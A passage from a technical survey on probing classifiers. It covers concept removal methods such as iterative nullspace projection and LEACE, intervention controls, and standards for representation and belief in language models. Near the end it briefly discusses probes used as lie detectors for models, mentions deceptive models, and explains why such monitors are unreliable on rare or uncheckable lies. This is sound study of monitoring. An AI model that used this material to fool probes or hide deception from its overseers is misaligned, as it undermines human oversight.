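The subsets weren't perfectly uniform, because the parser that assigned the tenses agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe still detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks, which have less room for information the task doesn't need.

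These experiments show that a probe gives about the same score whether or not tense could have been useful, so the score is no evidence about whether a network trained on ordinary sentences uses tense.

### Removing a concept step by step

If a model uses a concept, removing the concept from its features should make its output worse. The usual starting point is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. It works as follows:

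1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Delete the part of every feature vector that lies along the probe's weights. For a single weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1, the edited features are $h' = h - (\hat{w}^\top h)\,\hat{w}$.
3. Train a new probe on the edited features and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common label.

The repetition is necessary because a probe's weights and the concept direction can differ. In the encoder $(c+n,\; n)$, deleting the direction of the perfect probe, $(1,-1)$, leaves $n + c/2$ in both outputs. The old probe now always returns zero, but the features still depend on $c$. If $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $n$ is normally distributed with a variance of 1, a new probe is right 69% of the time. Deleting the new probe's direction removes the remaining trace of $c$, but it also removes $n$, leaving both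 outputs at zero for every input, so even a model that used only the nuisance $n$ would fail completely.

Many studies delete only the first direction a probe finds. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this shortcut on small networks trained to keep track of a running state, such as how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs. In the bracket task, the networks lost almost a third of their task accuracy after the deletion, even though a new probe could decode the nesting depth as well as before. This shows that the networks were sensitive to that direction, but not whether they needed the nesting depth, because the depth could still be decoded.

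Deleting what a probe finds may also leave accuracy unchanged even though the model uses the concept, because the model relies on a second copy that the first probe didn't need. When Jiang kept deleting subspaces until linear probes failed, two pretrained language models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy. Deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 0.03.

Iterative nullspace projection guarantees only that the linear probes trained along the way no longer work on the edited features. The failure of the final attempt to train a linear probe suggests that other linear probes won't work either, but nonlinear probes may still succeed.

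### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this procedure to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed one grammatical property at a time from the last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word. Since any deletion can do damage, they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on text in which it could see the word it had to predict. Without any deletion, its accuracy was 94%.

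| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Correct words, random deletion | Correct words, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
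| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The probe for the start of a phrase did 26 points better than guessing, but deleting this property didn't lower BERT's accuracy. The probe for types of name beat guessing by only 7 points, yet deleting that property lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion, though six properties are too few to estimate one. They also point out that an earlier layer may have already used phrase boundaries, so the result covers only what happens after the last layer.

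The first row says very little. BERT's features have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them destroys nearly everything, whichever ones they are.

The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is better because the errors were the kind expected from a model that had lost that information. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and removed the 12-tag version of part of speech. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while random deletion left it at 84%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT predicted a noun or verb in place of 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and 3,982 after it.

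To check for unintended damage, the researchers gave the deleted labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. With the 12 tags, accuracy recovered to 97%, about the same as when unedited features are given the same labels and retraining. With grammatical relations, it reached only 74%, so the deletion had removed other information as well. This check can understate the damage, because retraining can also repair damage unrelated to the property.

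### Removal in one step

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a formula. It rests on a theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average features:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid z = i] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{for every class } i$$

One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as high as the loss at the class's average prediction. If all classes have the same average features, a linear probe makes the same average prediction for each class, so always predicting that value gives a loss at least as low.

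There are many ways to make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the features least. For a concept with two values, let $a$ be the difference between the two class averages, $\mu$ the overall average, and $w = \Sigma_h^{-1}a$ the weights of a least-squares probe. The formula then reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w^\top (h - \mu)}{w^\top a}\; a$$

The probe's weights measure how much of the concept is present, and the difference of means gives the direction to subtract. In the encoder $(c+n,\; n)$, the weights $(1,-1)$ recover $c$, and the difference of means lies along $(1,0)$. Subtracting $c$ times $(1,0)$ leaves $(n,\; n)$, which removes the concept and preserves the nuisance, whereas iterative nullspace projection destroyed both.

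The guarantee covers every linear probe on the data used to compute the averages, but it doesn't extend to other data or to nonlinear probes. For example, the two classes of the product $ab$ in the encoder $(a, b, 3n)$ already have equal averages, so LEACE would leave the product decodable by a probe with one hidden layer.

The method used to remove a concept can change the layer where that concept appears to matter most. Iterative nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions to remove part of speech from one layer of BERT and still left some linear information about it, while LEACE deleted 17. Removing part of speech affected word prediction most at layer 6 with iterative nullspace projection, but at layer 11 with LEACE.

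*LEACE* also removes part of speech from every layer of a language model in turn, recomputing the formula after each edit. For LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions left it at 0.69. An older method that also makes the class averages equal, but changes the features more, raised it to 3.24. So the size of the increase can't directly measure how much the model relies on the concept.

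The results for Pythia 12B suggest that LEACE also disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. The model's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, compared with 2.66 for guessing from the frequencies of words and word pieces alone. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should still do better than this kind of guessing, which uses no context. Part of the increase is probably due to later layers receiving features unlike those they received in training.

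### Correlated concepts and tasks

Concept removal relies on a probe or on class averages, and a feature correlated with the concept can distort both. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even if the encoder represents the concept separately and a probe could decode it perfectly without the correlated feature.

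Their example is a model that predicts a person's profession from an encoder with two outputs, $t$ and $c$. The sign of $t$ gives the profession, and the sign of $c$ gives the gender. Suppose the data points $(t, c)$ are $(1,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,3)$, and their mirror images $(-1,-1)$, $(-1,-2)$ and $(1,-3)$. The signs of $t$ and $c$ match in four of the six cases.

A gender probe with weights $(0,1)$ makes no errors, and the nearest examples are 1 away from its boundary. A probe with weights $(0.5,\, 0.5)$ also makes no errors, but its nearest examples are 1.41 away. Training that maximizes the margin therefore produces the second probe. It gives profession as much weight as gender because profession helps with $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the examples closest to the boundary.

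Deleting this probe's direction turns the first output into $(t-c)/2$. A model that predicts profession from the sign of the first output never used gender, and it was right in all six cases before the deletion. Afterwards, the first output for $(1,2)$ is $-0.5$, which gives the wrong profession, and for $(1,1)$ it is 0. The deletion was meant to remove gender, but it made the model's predictions depend on it. A second step deletes what is left, and the model can only guess. Amnesic probing would count this drop in accuracy as evidence that the model had used gender.

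Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on classifiers that should not use the concept. Like Ravichander and colleagues, they trained these classifiers on data where the concept had only one value. One task was to detect contradictions between sentences, with the presence of negation words such as "nobody" as the concept. Two other tasks used tweets, with the tweet author's gender or race as the concept. The fourth was an artificial task in which sentence length was correlated with the presence of number words.

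Removing negation eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing at every tested level of correlation between negation and contradiction, but not when the two were uncorrelated. The tweet classifiers' accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In the artificial task with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop after about seven steps. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before the removal began.

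They propose a spuriousness score for checking the result of a removal. It uses only the examples in which the usual pairing of concept and task breaks down:

$$\psi = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier on these examples}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on these examples}} \right|$$

If the clean classifier gets 90% of them right and the edited one gets 60%, the score is 0.33. But a high score doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the concept. A classifier that has lost all its information and guesses between two answers gets 50% right and scores 0.44. The score is most useful alongside the accuracy on the other examples, which stays high if the classifier relies on the concept and falls if the removal has simply destroyed information.

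LEACE has this problem too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a two-valued task and a two-valued concept are correlated, no edit can hide the concept from linear probes both on the whole dataset and among examples with the same task label, and still keep any linear information about the task.

Suppose the outputs are $(t + \text{noise},\; c)$, where $t$ and the concept $c$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ and have a correlation of 0.8. Both outputs then have different averages for the two values of $c$, so LEACE subtracts $0.8c$ from the first one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the accuracy of a model that reads only the sign of the first output drops from 97.7% to 69%, the same loss that residualisation caused for shape and background. The edit also makes the first output depend on $c$ when $t$ is fixed, which it didn't before. Among examples with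 $t = 1$, it now averages 0.2 if $c = 1$ and 1.8 if $c = -1$.

He and colleagues propose removing only the differences between concept groups that share a task label. In this example, that leaves the first output and the model's accuracy unchanged. They tested the method on chest X-rays, where 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Linear probes for the diagnosis regained most of the accuracy they had lost with LEACE, while chest tubes remained about as hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. They designed it to protect patients' privacy, but the same difficulty arises when testing whether a model uses a concept. The method needs examples of every combination of task label and concept, so it can't help if the two always coincide.

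### Features behind the probe and features behind the output

Researchers can also trace which parts of the model produce the probe's score and which produce the model's next word. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced some of each model's layers with approximations built from many small components, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they listed the components that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the next word, then switched off different groups of these components. The table gives the results for Gemma.

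| Components switched off | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next word only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model detects a concept and chooses its next word through separate mechanisms. The middle rows support this for toxicity, where switching off components more than halved the probe's score without changing any next word. But the researchers excluded from each of these groups every component that contributed to the other result, which favours a clean separation. In the last row, the shared components mattered most to the probe for both concepts, and switching them off often changed the next word. For truthfulness, they accounted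 for nearly all of the probe's score.

The results for Llama were less consistent. Switching off the shared components raised the toxicity score instead of lowering it, and switching off the probe's own components had no effect on truthfulness. The test also covers only the next word, so it would miss a concept that affects what the model writes later.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar difference between what a probe for truth detects and what the model uses. Removing the components most closely aligned with the probe's direction changed the probe's output the most, but it affected the model's answers much less than removing components that the model also used.

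Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether changing a direction that responds to one concept affects only that concept. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on the features of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the autoencoders' units responded to a single concept. The researchers then increased the activation of the unit that best matched each concept value and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed.

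The target concept usually changed as intended, but other concepts changed too. To measure this, Mueller and colleagues divided the change in the target by the total change in all values of the other concepts. With nearly uncorrelated training data, the average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and types of autoencoder. There are about eight other values, so a ratio of 0.25 means that each changed, on average, roughly half as much as the target. Changing two units at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the units hardly interacted and each affected several concepts by itself.

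These side effects may be partly artificial. The researchers set each unit to five times its highest value in the training data, far outside the model's normal range. They also measured the effects with probes, and a probe that subtracts a nuisance signal would show a change in its concept even if only the nuisance signal had changed.

### Controls for an intervention

Before interpreting a change in behaviour, the researcher needs to know that the edit removed the concept. The simplest check, used by Jiang, is to train a new probe on the edited features. The probe's data should be separate from the data used to find the directions. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), removing three of 4,096 dimensions lowered a probe's accuracy at classifying a medical model's errors from 51.4% to 25.8%. On new data, removing directions found in the same way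 lowered it by only 0.2 points.

Deleting a random direction is a fair comparison only if it changes the representation about as much as deleting the probe's direction does. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/768 of the variance, and a concept direction may have far more. Jiang therefore also used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Measuring variance also showed that the result for one pretrained model was unusable. The probe's direction in that model had no more variance than a random one, and deleting it reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, whereas fully deleting the concept removed almost all of the model's accuracy.

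An edit to one concept should also be checked for effects on others. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited BERT's features to change whether they represented the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. They then measured how completely this had changed and whether the edit had also affected the number of another noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". They measured both with probes trained on separate data in which the two nouns' numbers were uncorrelated, so relying on one noun's number would not help a probe predict the other's.

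No method did well on both measures at every layer. Methods that switched the subject from singular to plural did much better than methods that removed its number, and Canby and colleagues suggest that the well-known failures of removal shouldn't count against interventions in general. Their completeness measure sets a strict standard for removal, though, because it requires a probe trained on unedited features to give singular and plural equal probability. After LEACE turns $(c+n,\; n)$ into $(n,\; n)$, a probe that reads the first output may still give confident answers. The removal would then score close to zero for completeness, even though those answers are unrelated to the concept.

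A better argument for switching a concept instead of removing it is that the resulting representation is more like one an image could produce. In the encoder $(a, b, 3n)$, removing shape sets $a$ to 0, which no image does, so later layers may respond in ways unrelated to how they normally use shape.

Unnatural features can also make it look as if the model uses a concept that it ignores. Suppose an encoder outputs $(c,\; 0)$ and the next layer reads only the second value, so $c$ has no effect. A researcher searching for a direction that controls the model's answer might find $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The researcher then takes an input where $c$ is $-1$ and replaces its features' component along this direction with the component from an input where $c$ is $+1$. This changes the features from $(-1,\; 0)$ to $(0,\; 1)$. The second value, which is always 0 without the intervention, is now 1, so the model's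 answer changes as it would if the model used $c$.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions push features outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the directions that changed, but it can activate pathways that are inactive on real inputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers still have no established way to tell the two cases apart, because they don't know the mechanism of a real network. They can at least compare edited features with those of real inputs, and check whether an edit towards "plural" has the same effect as a plural sentence.

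An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that a probe's direction may play a part in a model's reasoning and still be poor for steering it. In the encoder $(c+n,\; n)$, adding the probe's weights $(1,-1)$ to the features raises $c$ by 2 but also lowers $n$ by 1, and the two changes could cancel in the output. A null result, such as the one for steering between types of reasoning, is therefore informative only if the researcher has shown that the intervention changed the concept and little else.

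*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no editing. The method computes the gradient of a language model's prediction loss with respect to the model's features and measures how much of the squared gradient lies in the probe span. It compares this with a random subspace of the same size, then subtracts the result for a control task with random labels. In Pythia-1B, the gradient's concentration in the part-of-speech probe span peaked early in training and then declined, though it stayed above the baseline. The probe's accuracy did not show the same decline.

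The method needs no unnatural features, but it still depends on the probe's weights. In the encoder $(c+n,\; 0.1n)$, the perfect probe for $c$ has weights $(1,-10)$. If the model used only the second output, $c$ would have no effect on the loss, but 99% of the squared gradient would still lie along the probe's weights, compared with an average of 50% for a random direction. The control task corrects for memorisation but not for this error, so a researcher would need the concept direction as well as the probe's weights to detect it.

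## What a probe result can establish

Experiments on concept removal show that a probe can find a concept the model doesn't need. Researchers draw different conclusions from this about what a successful probe establishes.

Belinkov draws the most cautious conclusion from a probe's score, which is only that the features correlate with the concept. Early probing papers concluded more. They interpreted a high score as a sign that the features were of good quality, or that the information was readable or extractable, and a low score as a sign that it was absent. They often left these terms undefined.

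A high probe score is a reason to suspect that a model uses a particular concept, but it isn't proof. The evidence in Belinkov's survey is mixed. In one study, models tended to make predictions consistent with the properties that were easiest to extract, as measured by description length. In another, the features on which probes did well didn't match the features that mattered when the network was fine-tuned on the same task.

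### The dispute over decoding the brain

Neuroscientists had a similar debate about classifiers trained on brain activity. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that successful decoding is strong evidence of what brain activity represents.

They also set out the best case for it. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, roughly as a linear classifier does. If a linear classifier can recover a property from some brain activity, a single downstream neuron could too, so the property is already in a format the brain can use. The same reasoning supports linear probes on artificial networks, which also compute weighted sums of their features.

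Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Most neurons in the visual area MT respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet classifiers trained on brain scans decode motion better from V1, and in one study their accuracy was 86% for V1 and 65% for MT. A classifier's failure is no more reliable as evidence, since in macaques, classifiers trained on scans could not identify individual faces from areas where single-neuron recordings show a strong signal for identity.

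Part of this criticism doesn't apply to artificial networks, because a probe gets the same numbers as the network's next layer, whereas a brain scanner averages over patches more than two millimetres wide. But linear probes, like brain decoders, use any information that improves their predictions, even if the network doesn't use it. For example, if an encoder outputs $(c+n,\; 0.1n)$, where $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $n$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a probe can recover $c$ exactly by subtracting ten times the second output from the first. A next layer that adds the two outputs gets $c + 1.1n$, which has the correct sign only about 82% of the time. The probe's score shows what a next layer could do with these features, which may be more than the actual one does.

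A probe can also give a false impression of the format of a representation. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. The last binary digit, for example, is 1 for odd numbers. If the features have one unit for each possible final decimal digit, a linear probe can decode that binary digit just by adding up the units for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

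Ritchie and colleagues recommend connecting the decoded patterns to behaviour. They want a model of how behaviour depends on the pattern, because a simple correlation could also arise if a brain region carried information that only correlates with what the brain uses. In two studies they cite, people took longer to categorise objects whose brain patterns lay close to the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of decisions predicts. For a language model, a researcher could check whether the model's confidence in its answers is lowest for inputs near the probe's boundary. That would still be weaker evidence than a good intervention, which is much easier to carry out in an artificial network than in a brain.

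### Use and the possibility of error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets a higher standard for claiming that features represent a concept. The features must carry information about the concept (information), the model must use that information for its task (use), and it must be possible for the features to represent the concept incorrectly (misrepresentation). Harding describes these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

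The main argument for the criteria of use and misrepresentation is that researchers talk about representation to explain behaviour. Use helps to explain a model's successes, and misrepresentation helps to explain its failures. Harding imagines a BERT model, trained to judge grammar, that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". The model may have treated "waltzes" as a verb, but this explanation makes sense only if its features can represent a word's part of speech incorrectly.

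A probe that succeeds on held-out data is enough for the information criterion. The test for use is an edit that changes the features from $h$ to $h'$ and meets two conditions:

$$H(g(h')) > H(g(h)), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(h')\big) \approx 0$$

Here $g(h)$ is the probabilities that a probe for the concept assigns to the labels, and $H$ measures their uncertainty. The probe $g_Y$ predicts another property $Y$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much its predictions change. The edit must make the concept probe's predictions less certain without changing the predictions for other properties. Both conditions must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for how later layers read the features.

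If removing information about a concept from the model's representations makes the output worse in the expected way, the model uses the concept. For example, a model continuing the phrase "the man with the children" should assign about equal probability to "is" and "are" after the edit removes information about singular and plural. If it switches from "is" to "was" instead, the edit has probably disturbed something else.

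The researcher tests for misrepresentation by editing the features until the probes output the correct label. In the example, the probes should then label "waltzes" as a noun, and BERT should assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

The results depend on which probes count as plausible stand-ins, which Harding leaves as an open problem. Suppose the encoder outputs the features $(c+n,\; n)$ and the next layer reads only the first. An input with $c = 1$ and $n = -1.5$ has the features $(-0.5,\; -1.5)$. The perfect probe subtracts the second feature from the first and correctly gets 1. The next layer gets $-0.5$ and acts as if $c$ were $-1$. The features therefore misrepresent the concept when judged by the next layer, even though they are correct when judged by the probe. Harding's approach favours judging by the next layer, but in a real network it is hard to know how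 that layer uses the features.

Existing intervention methods, including iterative nullspace projection, do not meet these conditions. One method replaces the features of one input with those of a second input that differs only in the concept. This assumes that the model represents the second input correctly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. Harding suggests instead adjusting the features step by step, with a penalty whenever the predictions of probes for other properties change.

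Two properties may be so closely connected that no edit can change one without changing the other. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which one the features represent. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard develop this problem through a thought experiment in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*. A neuroscientist trains a classifier to tell living from non-living things using brain scans of people looking at pictures. All the living things in the pictures happen to be small and all the others large, so a colleague who sorts the same scans by size gets an equally good classifier.

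Suppose a decoder places the brain pattern for a cow on the "non-living" side. If the patterns represent life, this is an error. If they represent size, the cow belongs with the large objects and there is no error. Decoding alone therefore cannot identify a misrepresentation. Pictures of large animals and small objects would separate the two readings, but Gessell and colleagues reply that some other unnoticed property might fit the new data equally well. Since that is true of most experiments, it is a weak reason to give up on designs that vary the candidate properties independently, though it is a good reason to be modest about exactly which property a probe has found.

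*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so the same features could represent a concept for one task and not for another, which makes claims about representation less general. The paper also rejects Harding's misrepresentation criterion, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success at a task. These objections matter more for a general theory of representation than for judging a probing study. An intervention can only show that the model uses the features on the tasks the researcher tried. If correcting a concept corrects the model's answer, that is good evidence of use under either definition of representation.

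### Standards for belief

Levinstein and Herrmann's work on truth probes led them to ask what a probe would have to find for it to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, which a model can meet to varying degrees.

To meet the accuracy requirement, a probe's outputs must be mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer, since true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes claims such as "humans have free will". Accuracy alone is also not enough, as earlier truth probes showed when they failed on negated statements.

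Coherence requires a probe's probabilities to be consistent with each other. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1 and a paraphrase about 0.9. The requirement also applies to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence too weak a standard alone, because other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, satisfy it about as well as truth does.

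Uniformity requires the same way of reading the features to work across subjects. A direction that stands for "true" in statements about cities and "false" in statements about numbers would fail. This matters in practice because people want to use such a probe on questions they can't answer themselves. A model might represent truth differently for every subject, but it would then have no single representation that works like a belief.

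Use requires the representation to guide what the model does, as a belief would. Suppose a customer wants to save money, and a model recommends a $50 record player over a similar one for $75. If researchers push the model's features for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false", it should recommend the $75 player because it is "cheaper". Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would give different answers.

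Herrmann and Levinstein don't need Harding's misrepresentation criterion, because a model that can mark statements as true or false can also mark one wrongly.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested language models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their features along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects.

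These results support the idea that language models have something like beliefs, but a probe's accuracy across several subjects does not by itself show uniformity, meaning that the model represents truth the same way in each subject. Suppose an encoder's features are $(t, 0)$ for statements about cities and $(0, t)$ for statements about numbers, where $t$ is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false. A probe trained on both subjects can use the weights $(1, 1)$ and make no mistakes, although the encoder represents truth with a different feature for each subject. Testing the probe on a subject that was not in its training data is therefore more informative.

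### Do capable models need linear structure?

Some researchers consider linear structure informative in itself because they assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions. Reblitz-Richardson, for example, relies on this hypothesis when comparing moral concepts by the angles between their probes.

The best argument for this view rests on a theorem by Uselis and colleagues. Under the theorem's conditions, a model that reliably handles new combinations of familiar concepts must have additive features. Linear structure in a capable model would then help explain its abilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adds a different kind of evidence. It analyses features as combinations of words with roles, such as subject, verb and object, and uses this analysis to construct linear probes. A probe derived from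 an account of how the features are built is more informative than one that only fits the labels.

Kutluozen and colleagues reply that high probe accuracy is not sufficient for linear structure, since linear probes also succeed on random features, nor necessary, since they can fail under superposition. They also expect a general-purpose encoder to represent far more than any chosen list of concepts.

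The more often probes succeed on encoders that lack a structure, the less a successful probe should raise someone's confidence that the structure is there. Suppose a probe would succeed on 95% of encoders that have the structure and on 80% of those that don't. Someone who thought the structure 50% likely should raise that only to 54% after a success. If the probe would succeed on just 10% of encoders without the structure, they should raise it to 90%. Comparisons with untrained networks and raw inputs give a rough estimate of how often probes succeed without the structure.

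The two views are more compatible than they look. The argument from ability requires the concepts to combine additively, but it doesn't require them to account for most of the variance. The encoder $(a, b, 3n)$, for example, is additive, but its background term $3n$ accounts for most of the variance. The argument also applies only to what a model does well. In the study of engineering sketches, linear probes succeeded where the models' own answers were poor, so the models' abilities gave no reason to expect linear structure.

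### What a more complex probe changes

When a linear probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the features is enough to give the concept, whereas a nonlinear probe may have done much of the computing itself. Ritchie and colleagues note that neuroscientists would reject the decoder's dictum for nonlinear classifiers, because these can extract information that the brain couldn't use.

A nonlinear probe can still be a useful clue. Researchers studying a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello at first needed a nonlinear probe to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later found that a linear probe works if the labels are "empty", "mine" and "theirs", from the perspective of the player to move. If whose piece it is and whose turn it is are each written as $+1$ or $-1$, the piece's colour is their product, which a linear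 probe can't compute. The nonlinear probe had found real information about the board, but its labels didn't match how the network represented it.

Harding distinguishes two purposes of probes that call for different limits on the probe's complexity. A simple probe is better for locating the layers where a concept is easy to extract. A probe that stands in for later layers should be able to do what those layers do, which may include nonlinear steps.

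### Probes as detectors

Someone who only wants a working detector can ignore most of these questions. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of brain–machine interfaces, which decode brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. The designers of these interfaces care whether the cursor or limb moves as the user wants, and make no claims about what the neurons represent.

A probe's accuracy on held-out data predicts its accuracy in use if each combination of features and label occurs equally often in both, because expected accuracy depends only on those frequencies. This is true even for a probe that relies entirely on a correlate of the concept. For example, a shape probe that uses only the background stays accurate as long as squares and hearts keep their usual backgrounds.

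*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses truth probes to measure how coherent a language model's beliefs are after fine-tuning. The researchers trained the probes on the original model with 1,600 statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts. They checked the probes on held-out data before applying them to fine-tuned versions, and the AUROC was 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B. This check on the original model is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the probes still work on the fine-tuned ones, because fine-tuning can change the features that a given sentence produces.

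A detector can also fail because the link between the concept and its correlate changes, as it did for truth probes when researchers negated the statements. It can also fail on inputs that belong to neither class. Gessell and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes dogs from cats by how friendly or aloof they are. It would confidently label a friendly-looking teddy bear a dog but could only guess about a rabbit, even though a rabbit has much more in common with dogs and cats than a teddy bear does.

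A logistic probe may be most confident about the inputs least like its training data, because its confidence depends only on an input's distance from the boundary. An input with a score of 3 gets a probability of 95%, and one three times as far from the boundary gets 99.99%, even if nothing like it occurred in training.

A detector's alarms are also less reliable when the event it detects is rare, even if each class looks exactly as it did in training. Suppose a detector catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. If half of all answers are lies, 99% of its alarms are correct, but if one answer in a thousand is a lie, only about 9% are.

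The detector view is weakest where a detector would be most useful. For example, people want a lie detector for answers they can't check, but without correct labels they can't measure how well it works on those answers. They need some other reason to think the probe responds to lying itself, and that requires evidence about how the model represents lying, which the detector view was supposed to make unnecessary.

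### Evidence for each claim

The table separates the claims that researchers base on probe results. Linear encoding here means that a concept always moves the features in the same direction, though the distance may vary. Additivity also requires that the distance not depend on the other concepts. A model can use a concept that is neither linearly encoded nor dominant. Attributing any of these properties to training also requires comparing the encoder with untrained copies and with the raw input.

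| Claim about the concept | Evidence required | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Better accuracy than guessing on held-out data, for a stated kind of probe and distribution | Accuracy no better than guessing on a large new sample from the same distribution |
| Linearly encoded | Minimal pairs from varied contexts that all move the features in the same direction | Different directions in different contexts (a failed linear probe is not enough, because of superposition) |
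| Additive with other concepts | Sums of one vector per concept value that predict the average features of new combinations, without projection onto the probe span | A substantial interaction, such as a larger change from square to heart in red figures than in blue ones |
| Dominant in the features | High reverse predictivity, together with an accurate probe for each concept | Low reverse predictivity under every reasonable coding of the concepts (this rules out only linear dominance, since curved encodings also score low) |
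| Used by the model | An edit that changes the concept and little else, and alters the output in the predicted way, more than comparable random edits do | Unchanged output on tasks that should depend on the concept, after an edit that removed every copy of it, including nonlinear ones |
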